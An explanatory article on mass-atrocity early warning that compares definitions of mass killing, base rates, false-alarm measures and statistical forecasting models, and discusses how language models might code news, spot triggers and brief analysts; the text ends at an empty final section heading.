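# Can AI monitors improve early warning of mass atrocities without adding false alarms?

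## What atrocity early warning tries to foresee

Atrocity early warning is the attempt to identify where armed groups are likely to start killing civilians on a large scale and, before the killing begins, to warn people who could do something about it. The field grew after the 1990s, when outside governments failed to stop the mass killings in Rwanda and Bosnia. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that more than 84 million civilians died in genocides and mass killings after 1900, compared with roughly 36 million combatants who died in wars.

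In *Data analytics to support early warning and early action*, Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of early warning as alerting decision makers to the possible "outbreak, escalation and resurgence" of violent conflict and helping them understand it. Early action, the use of a warning to prevent or limit violence, is a separate step that governments often fail to take. Of the 70 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, about 68 percent tried to predict the onset of conflict, and only 14 percent tried to predict the onset of genocide.

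### Who issues warnings

Museums and universities publish the forecasts that outsiders can check. The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run, has ranked the world's countries by risk every year since 2014. The Atrocity Forecasting Project, an academic effort that Goldsmith and Butcher describe in *Genocide Forecasting*, lists the 15 countries most at risk over a five-year period.

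At the United Nations, the Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide is responsible for early warning. The UN's *Outline of the mandate for the Special Adviser* directs the adviser to collect information on serious violations and to warn the Secretary-General, and through the Secretary-General the Security Council, of situations that might end in genocide. Much of this work is not public. In UN Geneva's *Global atrocity risks rising, warns new UN adviser* (2025), the current adviser described an office designed "to engage quietly" and to make public statements when necessary. Outsiders can therefore assess only the public part of the office's record.

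Governments also produce warnings for their own use. The United States has long sponsored the Political Instability Task Force (PITF), a group of researchers who build forecasting models, and its State Department had a bureau whose job was to "anticipate, prevent, and respond" to conflict. That bureau no longer exists, and *The End of CSO*, an article from the American diplomats' association (AFSA), questions whether the department can carry out its atrocity-prevention laws without it.

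Non-governmental organisations tend to respond to events as they unfold. Alerts on the Lemkin Institute's *Genocide Prevention* page include those for Sudan on 31 December 2025, Lebanon in April 2026 and Ethiopia in May 2026. Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022) note in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* that people in danger themselves also send warnings by text message from the field.

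### A yearly ranking and a running watch

The Early Warning Project ranks countries to identify those that look most like countries where a mass killing followed within a year or two. Its statistical model uses more than 30 variables, including population, infant mortality, coup attempts and limits on free discussion. Most are structural risk factors, which are traits that change slowly. The model estimates the probability that a new mass killing will begin within a two-year period in each of 168 countries. According to the project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*, it treats the top 30 as high risk and asks policy makers to look harder at those.

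The drawback of this method is delay. The model needs figures that cover nearly every country and go back decades, and most of them come out months after the year they describe. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) appeared in December 2024 with data that stopped at the end of 2023, so it did not account for the violence against protesters in Bangladesh or the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. The next edition had a similar delay. The project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, a summary of the 2025–26 results, ranks Myanmar, Chad and Sudan highest and India fourth. India's estimated risk, reported in The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*, was 7.5 percent, based on data from 2024. The estimate came out in December 2025, when the first of the two years it covered was almost over.

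Continuous monitoring means revising the estimate as news arrives. The Early Warning Project has done this with human forecasters. Its Public Opinion Pool invites anyone to post probabilities for about a dozen countries on a forecasting website and change them at any time. Statistical systems can do it too, if their inputs are recent enough. One example is VIEWS, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict rather than new atrocities. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute involved in VIEWS, reported that the system's projected 2026 death toll for Sudan more than doubled within a month. An annual list can't change that quickly. But a forecast that changes every month also has many more chances to be wrong, and a monitor that processes news all day has even more.

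### Four definitions of the event

Counting false alarms requires first defining what would make an alarm true. Four definitions matter here, and they differ more than their names suggest.

The Early Warning Project records a mass killing when a government or rebel armed group deliberately causes the deaths of at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in its own country within a year, targeting them as members of some group. Under the project's glossary, "deliberate" covers forced starvation, forced relocation and the destruction of medical supplies if the perpetrators could have expected widespread death, but not accidental deaths in battle. The targeted group may be ethnic, religious or political, or it may be a profession or the residents of particular villages.

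Dating the start requires another rule, which the Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) illustrates with Burkina Faso. After militant Islamist groups killed over 1,200 civilians there in 2023, the project added a new episode to its list and dated the onset to 2019, the first year in which the campaign had killed more than 100. A warning issued in 2021 would have come two years after the official onset but two years before the killings that put the country on the list. Anyone who trains or tests a monitor on such records has to decide which date to use, because that determines whether news from 2019 to 2022 counts as coming before or after the event.

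The PITF definition of mass killing, like the Early Warning Project's, requires 1,000 deaths and dates the start from the first year with 100. *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino, 2016) explains that the PITF counts the 1,000 over the whole period of sustained violence, and the definition covers only killings by states within their own borders. If an army killed 300 villagers a year for four years, the PITF rule would count a mass killing that began in the first year. The Early Warning Project would not count one, because no single year came near 1,000 deaths. The Early Warning Project does count killings by Islamist groups in Burkina Faso, which the PITF rule excludes because the groups are not a state.

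Political scientist Barbara Harff based the third definition on intent. She defines genocide and politicide as sustained policies by those in power, or by either side in a civil war, "intended to destroy, in whole or part" a communal or political group. The killers choose victims by communal identity in a genocide and by opposition to the regime in a politicide. Intent is hard to observe, so coders for PITF infer it from violence that lasts more than six months and kills a "substantial portion" of the group.

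Butcher and colleagues object that this inference leaves out every attempt that somebody stopped. They suggest East Timor in 1999 and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011 as possible examples, since all three were at high risk of genocide but are missing from the genocide record. Valentino's list of mass killings, also drawn up for the PITF, does include Ivory Coast, so an alarm raised there in 2010 would have been correct by that list and false by the genocide record.

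The Early Warning Project chose to forecast mass killing rather than genocide. *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* gives both statistical and political reasons. Harff found only 36 cases of genocide between 1955 and 1997, too few for a model to learn much from. The word can also serve partly as advocacy, as it did in late 2013, when France spoke of genocide in the Central African Republic while the Security Council was arguing over what kind of peacekeeping force to send. However, counting deaths does not capture preventing births within a group or taking its children away, which the 1948 Genocide Convention also covers.

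Butcher and colleagues' Targeted Mass Killing (TMK) dataset uses a scale instead of a single threshold. It includes episodes in which an organised armed force directly killed at least 25 people in a year, selected them by ethnic, religious or political identity, and meant to destroy the group or make its members fear for its survival. Coders then look for two kinds of evidence of greater intent, public statements and organised preparation such as separating people by identity. They combine the deaths and the evidence into a score from 1 to 8. An episode with fewer than 1,000 deaths but both kinds of evidence scores 5, higher than one with 1,000 deaths and only one kind.

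The dataset has 72 cases of genocide between 1955 and 2017 when the threshold is set at level 4, while PITF has 44. The two also differ on individual wars. PITF counts all of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, as one genocide, while Butcher and colleagues found only two massacres that met their criteria, both in 1965.

| Record | Deaths required | Killers included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
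| Early Warning Project | 1,000 within a year | States and armed groups in their own country | Cross-border killing; slower campaigns |
| PITF mass killing | 1,000 over the whole episode | States, at home | Killing by rebels; foreign victims |
| Harff's genocide and politicide | No fixed number; a "substantial portion" of the group | Governments, or either side in a civil war | Attempts that someone stopped |
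| Targeted Mass Killing | 25 in a year, then graded | Any organised armed force present in the country | Deaths from hunger and disease; killing that singles out no group |

Of these omissions, newspaper readers would notice cross-border killing first. The Early Warning Project does not count Russian forces' killing of civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killing of civilians in Yemen, or civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. It makes an exception only where a foreign force coordinates closely with the local government. The project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* gives the practical reason that wars between states have been too rare since 1945 for anyone to model the killing in them well. The essay acknowledges that much of the Holocaust took place outside Germany, and it leaves open the possibility of changing the rule if such wars become more common.

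The ranking's other large gap, though less visible, is escalation. It estimates the chance of an additional mass killing, with a different perpetrator or victim group, but not the chance that an existing one will get worse. Seven of the top 15 countries in the 2024–25 edition already had a mass killing under way. Sudan is the clearest case. The project lists a state-led episode in Darfur from 2003 and a second from April 2023, when the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that had fought alongside the army, went to war with it. The museum's May 2024 warning of imminent genocide in North Darfur concerned violence already in progress, whose escalation the ranking does not estimate.

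Any fixed threshold also depends on a count of deaths, and counts can differ widely. For South Sudan in the year to September 2018, Good Judgment Open's *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* cites 497 civilian deaths from one widely used database and 23,922 deaths from a later study. The second figure is not limited to targeted civilians, so the two are not directly comparable, but one is far below 1,000 and the other far above it, and the larger figure became available only after the event. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, argues in the collection by Zapata and colleagues for dropping such cut-offs and forecasting a continuous quantity over several periods. However, an official deciding whether to send an envoy would still need a cut-off.

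### How rare the event is

An event's base rate is the share of cases in which it happens. Researchers usually count cases in country-years, each being one country observed for one year. Goldsmith and Butcher report that genocides and politicides begin in about 0.5 percent of country-years, or less than one a year worldwide. Civil wars begin in about 1.8 percent, and coups, including failed ones, occur in about 6.2 percent. The Early Warning Project puts the rate of mass killing, a broader category than genocide and politicide, at about 1.4 percent of countries a year, or about two countries.

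That last figure is a slightly imprecise average. The project's foreword gives "one or two" countries a year. Its model's average risk of 1.6 percent over two years implies 2.7 onsets across 168 countries in that time, while the historical rate implies 4.7. The number also varies from year to year. In 2021 two new episodes began, for the first time since 2016, according to the Early Warning Project's *State of the World Mass Killing in 2021*.

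Ongoing killing is far more common than new killing. At the end of 2023, the project counted 21 episodes under way in 14 countries and had added two new ones. A forecaster could therefore score well by predicting that next year's killing will happen in the same places as this year's. Predicting an onset is much harder, but a warning of one might still come in time.

The rate also depends on the denominator. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, looked only at countries already in internal war or regime collapse. Of 126 such crises that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or politicide, or 28 percent. Because that rate applies only to countries already in crisis, it isn't comparable to a worldwide rate of 0.5 percent. Checking more often lowers the rate per check. A system that checks 168 countries every week makes 8,736 checks a year to find about two onsets,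 or roughly one in 4,400.

### The vocabulary of forecast errors

To turn a ranking into alarms, somebody has to choose a threshold, a probability or rank above which a country counts as flagged. After the forecast period, every country falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it was flagged and whether it had an onset. The example below uses invented numbers, with 200 countries, four onsets, and a system that flags 23 of the countries.

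| | Onset followed | No onset followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 176 | 177 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The 20 flagged countries where no onset followed are false alarms, or false positives. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of onsets that the system flagged, here 3 of 4 (75 percent). Precision is the share of flagged countries where an onset followed, here 3 of 23 (13 percent). Specificity is the share of countries without an onset that the system did not flag, here 176 of 196 (90 percent).

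All three numbers describe the same performance, but quoting only the first and the last would make the system look better. Specificity looks good because there are so many quiet countries, but wrongly flagging a tenth of them still produces about 20 false alarms, compared with 3 correct warnings. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, since a system that never flagged any country would be correct for 196 out of 200. If the event were about as common as a coup, with 12 onsets among the 200 countries, the same recall and specificity would give 9 correct warnings and about 19 false alarms. Precision would then rise to roughly a third without any improvement in the system.

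AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an onset ranks above a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If a system is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events it gives a 5 percent probability will occur. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a well-calibrated system gave only small probabilities and then tripled them all, its ranking and AUC would stay the same, but it would predict about three times as many onsets as occur.

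Calibration also affects which forecasts can fairly be called mistakes. India's 7.5 percent risk implies a 92.5 percent chance that no new mass killing begins there by the end of 2026, so the absence of one would not refute the estimate. It would still count as a false alarm for anyone who treats the top 30 countries as flagged. An alarm that leads someone to prevent a mass killing also appears in the table as a false alarm, unless the record of events used as ground truth includes failed attempts. When Goldsmith and Butcher scored one list of 15 countries against three such records, its recall ranged from 33 to 50 percent.

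### Four jobs for a language model

A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that can read a document and respond to instructions. An atrocity monitor could use one for four jobs.

An AI monitor could code reports by turning articles and witness accounts into event data, which are structured records of who did what to whom, where and when. The Early Warning Project's staff now decide whether a mass killing has begun by checking public datasets, official and NGO reports and the press, and by asking experts when the evidence is inconclusive. If doubt remains, they assume that nothing has changed. Faster coding might show earlier that a campaign has passed 100 deaths, but it can't count deaths that nobody reported.

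The second job is to spot signals of when violence will come. Valentino began looking for trigger events, sudden changes such as a coup or a new leader, because the task force's structural models could identify vulnerable countries but not predict the timing, and countries stayed on the high-risk list for years. News outlets report many of these changes within hours. Others may appear on social media, and Quscondy Abdulshafi of Freedom House, writing in Zapata and colleagues' collection, wants atrocity researchers to work with the platforms to analyze it with AI. Abdulshafi also notes that the volume of posts makes this difficult, as do local dialects whose meaning outsiders miss.

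A model could also read the evidence on a country and directly estimate the probability of an onset by a given date, as the volunteers in the Public Opinion Pool do. Calibration matters most here, because a model that estimates 20 percent where 2 percent is right will flag dozens of countries.

Finally, it could brief analysts by gathering what is known about a flagged country, so that a person can judge whether the alarm deserves attention. The Early Warning Project recommends this kind of deeper study for countries near the top of its list but acknowledges that it takes a lot of resources. The project's high-risk list has 30 countries each year, and it names six country reports, from Zimbabwe in 2016 to Uganda in 2024, as examples of its own work.

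## Ranking countries by risk with statistical models

A risk ranking depends on which past cases researchers compare, because that choice determines what the resulting probability means. For example, many people mistook the output of the first widely used model of genocide risk for the risk in the coming year, which the model could not estimate.

### Harff's comparison of crises

The CIA commissioned Harff's 2003 study after the Clinton administration called for work on early warning of genocide. Harff asked what distinguished the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide from the 91 that did not. This is a case-control design, which medical researchers use to study rare diseases by comparing the histories of people who fell ill with those of a sample of people who did not. With this design, researchers don't have to collect data on thousands of uneventful country-years.

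Harff's final model has six factors. Genocide was more likely after 15 years of frequent crises and in countries that had an earlier genocide, autocratic rule, or little foreign trade. It was also more likely where the rulers' ethnicity was a subject of political conflict and where they held an "exclusionary ideology", a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. The model classified about 74 percent of the crises correctly. Always answering "no genocide" would have been right 72 percent of the time but would have missed all 35 genocides. Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned* reports that Harff's model flagged 26 of the 35 and raised 25 false alarms.

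About half of those alarms were correct, a far higher share than any worldwide model has achieved. However, Harff started with countries already in crisis, and Hazlett found a problem in how the study chose its years. Harff measured the risk factors in the year before the killing for crises that led to genocide, but in a single year close to the start for other crises. The study therefore never tested whether the model could distinguish Rwanda in 1993 from Rwanda in 1991, when the country was also at war but genocide was three years away. An analyst using the model during a crisis would need to make that distinction.

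The design also inflated the model's probabilities. Genocide followed in 28 percent of Harff's cases but in less than 3.5 percent of all the years that countries spent in crisis. Anyone who read the model's output as the risk for the coming year would expect about eight times as many genocides as actually occurred.

Hazlett corrected the timing by measuring every country's risk factors before its crisis began. The model then estimated the chance of genocide during the crisis, and it did slightly better than the original, with 82 percent recall and 55 percent precision. But earlier genocide and the rulers' ethnicity no longer helped predict the outcome. Advocacy groups had been drawing up watch lists based partly on Harff's warning signs. The corrected estimate is also of limited use for predicting when a genocide will occur, since some of these crises lasted more than 40 years.

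Hazlett then built a model of the risk in the next year, still only for countries in crisis. It flagged 67 country-years, of which 14 were followed by genocide, for a recall of 56 percent and a precision of 21 percent. Of the 53 false alarms, 17 were early warnings of genocides that happened later. Eight of those were for Iraq, which the model flagged year after year in the 1980s until the killing of Kurds began in 1988. These figures come from the data Hazlett used to fit the model, so it would probably perform worse on new crises.

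### From country-years to a ranking

The Early Warning Project avoids these problems by including every country and every year, whether or not there is a crisis. *A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014) describes its original method, which averaged the forecasts of three models, one an approximation of Harff's, and covered only killings led by states. The project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* extended the forecast from one year to two. The project now uses a single model for killings by states and by other armed groups.

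The researchers begin with a table that has one row for each country in each year. The columns hold the predictors, and a final column records whether a new mass killing began soon afterwards. The Early Warning Project's predictors also include region, economic growth, deaths in battle, past mass killings, censorship, bans on political parties, and discrimination against ethnic groups.

The Early Warning Project uses only predictors that cover nearly all countries, go back at least to 1960, and come from a public source that updates them regularly. It also avoids measures that coders might have changed with hindsight. For example, someone who knows that a massacre took place in 1994 might rate the government of 1993 as more repressive than observers did at the time. The predictor would then look more accurate in tests than it would be in real forecasts. These rules exclude some promising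 signals, such as dangerous speech, for which no suitable data exist. They also can't correct for poor information from places that restrict outside observers, such as North Korea and Xinjiang.

The next step is logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

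$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik})}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability of an onset after country-year $i$, the $x$ values are that country's predictors, and the $\beta$ values are the weights. If a recent coup had a weight of 0.7 (an invented figure), it would roughly double the odds of an onset, raising a 2 percent risk to about 4 percent.

The difficulty is that there are many predictors and few onsets. Even if all 168 countries had complete data for 60 years, the table would have about 10,000 rows and, at 1.4 percent a year, about 140 onsets. With more than 30 predictors, ordinary logistic regression can find combinations that fit those onsets by chance and fail on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. The project's remedy is elastic-net regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights. In its usual form, the method chooses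 the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda\left[\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\beta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j^2\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of country-years and $y_i$ is 1 if an onset followed and 0 if not. The first part measures how badly the probabilities fit the past. It grows when the model gives a low probability to a country where killing followed, or a high one to a country that stayed quiet. The second part is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A predictor keeps its weight only if it improves the fit by more than the weight costs.

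$\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalty's two terms. The sum of absolute values removes weak predictors from the model by pushing their weights to exactly zero. The sum of squares shrinks large weights and spreads weight across predictors that tend to move together, such as censorship and limits on free discussion. Researchers usually put the predictors on a common scale first, so that the penalty affects them equally, and choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out data.

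Penalties of this kind have helped predict other rare events. *Predicting Fiscal Crises* (Hellwig, 2021) found that conventional econometric models could not beat a simple rule of thumb on new data, while elastic net and two other machine-learning methods predicted crises more accurately.

Before using the model, researchers fit it to earlier years and test it on later ones. Then they enter the latest figures for each country and rank the countries by estimated risk. In the Early Warning Project's tests, about two of every three countries with a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30. A random list of 30 out of 168 countries would include about 18 percent of them, so the ranking does much better than chance, but less well than the project first hoped. The project's *2014 Statistical Risk Assessment* expressed confidence that "nearly all" new state-led episodes would occur in the top 30.

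The project does not publish a false-alarm rate alongside this result, but one can be estimated roughly from the numbers above. If three to five onsets occur in two years and the top 30 includes two-thirds of them, two or three of the flagged countries will have an onset and 27 or 28 will not. Even a perfect ranking would leave at least 25 false alarms on a list of 30, because at most five countries would have an onset.

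### Predictors are not causes

A factor can help predict mass killing without contributing to it. The Early Warning Project uses a country's failure to accept an optional protocol to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights as a predictor, because countries that have not accepted it have had more mass killings. The project warns that persuading a government to sign would not necessarily make anyone safer. Large populations also predict mass killing, but policy makers cannot act on that.

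A country's region can lower its estimate in the same way. Haiti ranked 96th in the 2024–25 edition, down from 59th, although a gang attack in October 2024 killed at least 115 people. The project attributes the low rank partly to Haiti's location in the Americas, where mass killings have been less common. It also notes that Haiti's violence, though severe, had not systematically targeted a specific group of civilians. The low rank might therefore be right under the project's definition, but someone worried about Haiti would learn little from the regional explanation.

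A country's rank can also change when nothing has happened there. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th, mainly because the project had just recorded the mass killing that began there in 2019. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th while its data barely changed. The project attributes the jump to minor changes in the model and says such swings sometimes happen when a model uses many variables to predict a rare event. A year later, South Sudan was no longer in the top 30.

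The top of the list is steadier. Nine of the ten highest-ranked countries in 2024–25 were in the top ten again in 2025–26, with Nigeria replacing Ethiopia. Some of that stability comes from how the project measures risk. It names the 2021 coups in Chad, Sudan and Myanmar among the main reasons for those countries' high estimates. The model counts only coup attempts in the past five years, so it will soon stop counting these. Unless there are new attempts, the three estimates may then fall even if conditions in those countries do not improve.

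### Late data and a puzzling average

Because of the delay in the data, almost half of each two-year forecast period has passed by the time the ranking is published. For example, the Early Warning Project's *Summary Handout* (2025) for the latest edition is dated 15 December 2025.

The Early Warning Project's online tool is a partial remedy because it lets users change a country's figures. The project's 2024–25 edition ranked Bangladesh 13th, with a 4.9 percent risk, but the model had no data yet on the killing of protesters in 2024. If a user enters political killings as systematic and approved by top leaders, the risk rises to 8 percent and Bangladesh moves to 6th. Someone still has to notice the change and judge how to code it.

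The model's average two-year risk is 1.6 percent, but the historical rate implies about 2.8 percent. The project still says the model predicts "a similar number" of new episodes, which would make sense if 1.6 percent were the one-year risk. Earlier editions forecast risk over one year, so the comparison may be left over from them.

Another possibility is that the world has become less dangerous on the measures the model uses. The penalty alone should not cause the gap, because in the usual form of elastic net it does not apply to the constant $\beta_0$, so the average prediction matches the onset rate in the data used to fit the model. But the average prediction for today's countries can still be lower if, for instance, infant mortality has fallen. Hazlett found that, with other factors held at their averages, the yearly risk of genocide during a crisis fell from about 3 percent in the mid-1970s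 to under 0.5 percent in the 2000s.

Another possible explanation is that the estimates are too low. If so, and if the error affects every country's odds equally, Myanmar's 10.1 percent in the 2024–25 edition should have been about 17 percent. The project does not establish which explanation is right. The countries would rank in the same order either way, but anyone who sets an alarm at a fixed probability, or compares the model's estimates with a language model's, needs to know.

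### The Atrocity Forecasting Project's record

The Atrocity Forecasting Project has published more detail about its errors. Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues tested a version with two models in *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide* (2013). The first model estimates the chance of political instability in each country. The second combines that estimate with other predictors, such as past genocide, assassinations and upcoming elections, to estimate the chance of genocide or politicide. Because the first model estimates instability, the researchers, unlike Harff, did not have to limit themselves to countries already in crisis.

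They fitted the model to earlier data and tested it on 1988 to 2003. The full count appears in a presentation by Goldsmith (2016), in *Genocide Forecasting for Early Warning*, and covers 2,084 country-years:

| | Onset followed | No onset followed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 432 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 1,641 |

Goldsmith and colleagues report that the model flagged 10 of 11 onsets, missing only Kosovo in 1998, and correctly classified 79.2 percent of country-years without one. One alarm in 44 (2.3 percent) was correct. That is about four times better than flagging country-years at random, but it meant an average of 27 false alarms a year for 16 years.

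The researchers also made a new forecast for each year using only data from earlier years, and looked at the top 5 percent of countries, which is six or seven a year. This shorter list included six of the 11 onsets and missed five. Its precision was about 6 percent, meaning that about 6 percent of the listed countries had an onset in the forecast year. Rwanda ranked in the top 3 percent for 1994, but Bosnia was about 43 percent of the way down the full ranking for 1992, where few governments would look.

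These were forecasts of events that had already happened. For 2011–15 the project published a list of 15 countries, based on data ending in 2010. Goldsmith and Butcher later compared it with warnings by the UN's special advisers, countries that Genocide Watch had moved to its "extermination" stage, and PITF's list of genocides and politicides.

| Record | Hits | False alarms | Missed countries | Reported AUC |
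|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings, as published | 4 | 11 | 8 | 0.86 |
| UN warnings, with Burundi | 5 | 10 | 8 | – |
| Genocide Watch | 4 | 11 | 5 | 0.81 |
| PITF | 1 | 14 | 1 | 0.96 |

The table has two rows for the UN because Goldsmith and Butcher count Burundi as a hit in their text but leave it out of their main results table. Burundi ranked ninth on the project's list, and the UN issued a warning about it in 2015. Including it raises the UN's recall from 33 to 38 percent.

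A UN warning is also weak evidence of a successful forecast, because it means that officials were worried, not that a genocide had begun. Timing also weakens the Genocide Watch result. The project published its list in August 2012, but all four Genocide Watch hits (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Syria, Uganda and Libya) date from 2011. The forecast for the Central African Republic was more useful, because the country topped the list before the 2013 coup, while the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, began to express serious concern only afterwards.

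In the PITF result, the AUC was 0.96, but 14 of the 15 countries listed were false alarms. Both figures are possible because PITF recorded only two onsets, in the Central African Republic and Iraq. Even a perfect ranking, with an AUC of 1, would have listed 13 countries that had no onset.

However, the AUC of 0.96 comes from a re-run, not from the published list. The project had not saved its original scores, and when Goldsmith and Butcher ran the program again, the forecasts came out slightly different, probably because of software updates. With two onsets among 142 countries, the AUC is based on 280 pairs of one country with an onset and one without. Iraq was not on the published list, so the 14 falsely flagged countries all ranked above it, and those 14 wrongly ordered pairs limit the list's AUC to 0.95. The re-run's AUC of 0.9643 means that only ten pairs were in the wrong order, so Iraq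 must have ranked 12th or higher. That would have put it on the list and turned the project's one miss into a hit. Because there were only two onsets, this one change would have raised recall from 50 to 100 percent.

Goldsmith and Butcher also compared their list with annual forecasts by Harff and the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr. For the three years in which both were available, they used UN warnings as the test:

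| | Countries listed over three years | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrocity Forecasting Project | 45 | 8 | 37 | 17.8% |
| Harff and Gurr | 57 | 7 | 50 | 12.3% |

Their text reports 40 false alarms and a precision of 14.9 percent for Harff and Gurr, but the yearly false alarm counts of 18, 15 and 17 add up to 50. When they treated both groups' 2011 lists as five-year forecasts, the project's list of 15 countries had five hits and Harff and Gurr's list of 20 had four. They found no statistically significant difference, but the project's shorter list gave officials fewer countries to watch.

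Harff and Gurr later gave Goldsmith and Butcher a revised forecast for 2011 that predicted the same event with a different statistical method. Changing the method left only eight of their original countries on the new list of 20.

### Two current lists and the absence of Sudan

The Atrocity Forecasting Project's *The Forecasts* (2024) ranks countries by risk for 2024–26. The project produced the ranking on 25 February 2024 with data through 2022, after withdrawing an earlier version because of a data error. The table compares this ranking with the top half of the Early Warning Project's latest high-risk list.

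| Rank | Early Warning Project, 2025–26 | Atrocity Forecasting Project, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myanmar | Afghanistan |
| 2 | Chad | Pakistan |
| 3 | Sudan | Somalia |
| 4 | India | Tajikistan |
| 5 | Burkina Faso | Nigeria |
| 6 | Pakistan | Iran |
| 7 | Afghanistan | Yemen |
| 8 | Nigeria | Philippines |
| 9 | Yemen | Syria |
| 10 | Guinea | Egypt |
| 11 | Niger | Cameroon |
| 12 | Indonesia | Turkey |
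| 13 | Ethiopia | Rwanda |
| 14 | DR Congo | Chad |
| 15 | Iran | Ethiopia |

Seven countries appear in both columns. The Early Warning Project's full top 30, which extends to Russia, China and Tajikistan, includes 12 of the Atrocity Forecasting Project's 15. The lists differ most at the top. Of the Early Warning Project's first five countries, only Chad is on the other list. The other four, Myanmar, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso, are not even among the five further countries that the Atrocity Forecasting Project places at "substantial risk". Some difference is expected because the projects forecast different events and the newer list uses data from two years later. But these four countries were also in the Early Warning Project's top ten the year before.

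Sudan's absence is the most surprising. It ranked second on the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list for 2016–20 and 11th for 2021–23, and the project's forecast page does not explain why it disappeared. The data ended before war broke out in April 2023, so the war could not have raised Sudan's score, but that does not explain why the score fell. The project might have excluded Sudan because its records showed a genocide already in progress. Hazlett left out such years, reasoning that an onset cannot occur during them. Missing data or a change in the model could also explain the absence. The project has published its data and code, so readers could check these explanations.

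Since then, the killing in Sudan has become much worse. Particle.news' *UN Reports Find Genocide in Darfur* summarises a UN human rights report that counted at least 11,300 civilians killed in 2025, more than two and a half times the previous year's total. It also says a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the Rapid Support Forces committed genocidal acts against the Fur and Zaghawa communities in El Fasher, a city in Darfur. Genocide Watch has drafted a UN resolution that condemns ethnically targeted attacks and starvation in Sudan as acts of genocide.

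Whether this counts as a miss depends on the date of onset. The Early Warning Project dates the start of the Rapid Support Forces' mass killing in Darfur to 2023, within the period of the Atrocity Forecasting Project's previous list. That list included Sudan, so it would count as a hit. If coders decide that a separate genocide began in El Fasher in 2025, the current list missed it. The distinction would have made little difference to anyone who consulted the list in 2024 to decide where to look.

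Myanmar has also moved on and off the list. It ranked sixth for 2011–15, was absent for 2016–20, ranked eighth for 2021–23, and was absent again for 2024–26. The Early Warning Project dates the mass killing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, to 2016, when Myanmar was off the list. It dates another mass killing, of suspected opponents of the military junta, to 2021, when Myanmar was back on it.

A model that forecasts deaths can rank Sudan highly because the country is already at war. PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Predicting the deadliest countries is easier than predicting a new genocide, since many wars continue from one year to the next, but it may be more useful for a country in Sudan's position.

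### Predictive power fades

All these models assume that the conditions that preceded past killings will precede future ones. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested that assumption on a well-known model of political instability, whose most important predictor was partial democracy with factional politics. Other researchers had published the model in 2010 and reported high accuracy. Bowlsby and colleagues found that its predictive power peaked from 1995 to 2004, the same years the original researchers had used to test it, and that it performed relatively poorly afterwards.

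The Arab uprisings of 2011 explained part of the decline, but not all of it. They broke out in autocracies, where the model predicted little risk of instability. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

They did not test a model of mass killing, and mass killings begin too rarely for anyone to detect such a decline quickly. For example, Hazlett checked the corrected version of Harff's model against 18 crises that began after Harff's data ended. The model predicted 1.4 genocides and none occurred. It may have begun to overestimate the risk, but even if it were still accurate, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing no genocides.

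Genocide forecasts that depend on predicting instability are still likely to get worse if instability becomes harder to predict. Harff found that nearly all genocides happen during or just after political upheaval, and the Atrocity Forecasting Project's 2013 model used predicted instability as an input.

Newer algorithms face the same difficulty. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for its best model, which combines economic and political data with records of events reported in the news. The data cover 2000 to 2023, and 11 percent of the country-years had an instability event, about eight times the Early Warning Project's yearly rate for mass killing. The model's high score therefore does not show how well it would predict a much rarer event, or how well it would do in a period when the causes of instability had changed.

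Refitting a model with recent data can help, though each year adds only one or two onsets from which to estimate the weights. The Early Warning Project updates its data annually and revises the model about every five years. It found that two of three onsets fell in the top 30 in the years it tested, but that share could be higher or lower over the next five years. Researchers would have to score an AI monitor and the ranking on the same recent onsets to find out whether the monitor does better.

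## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

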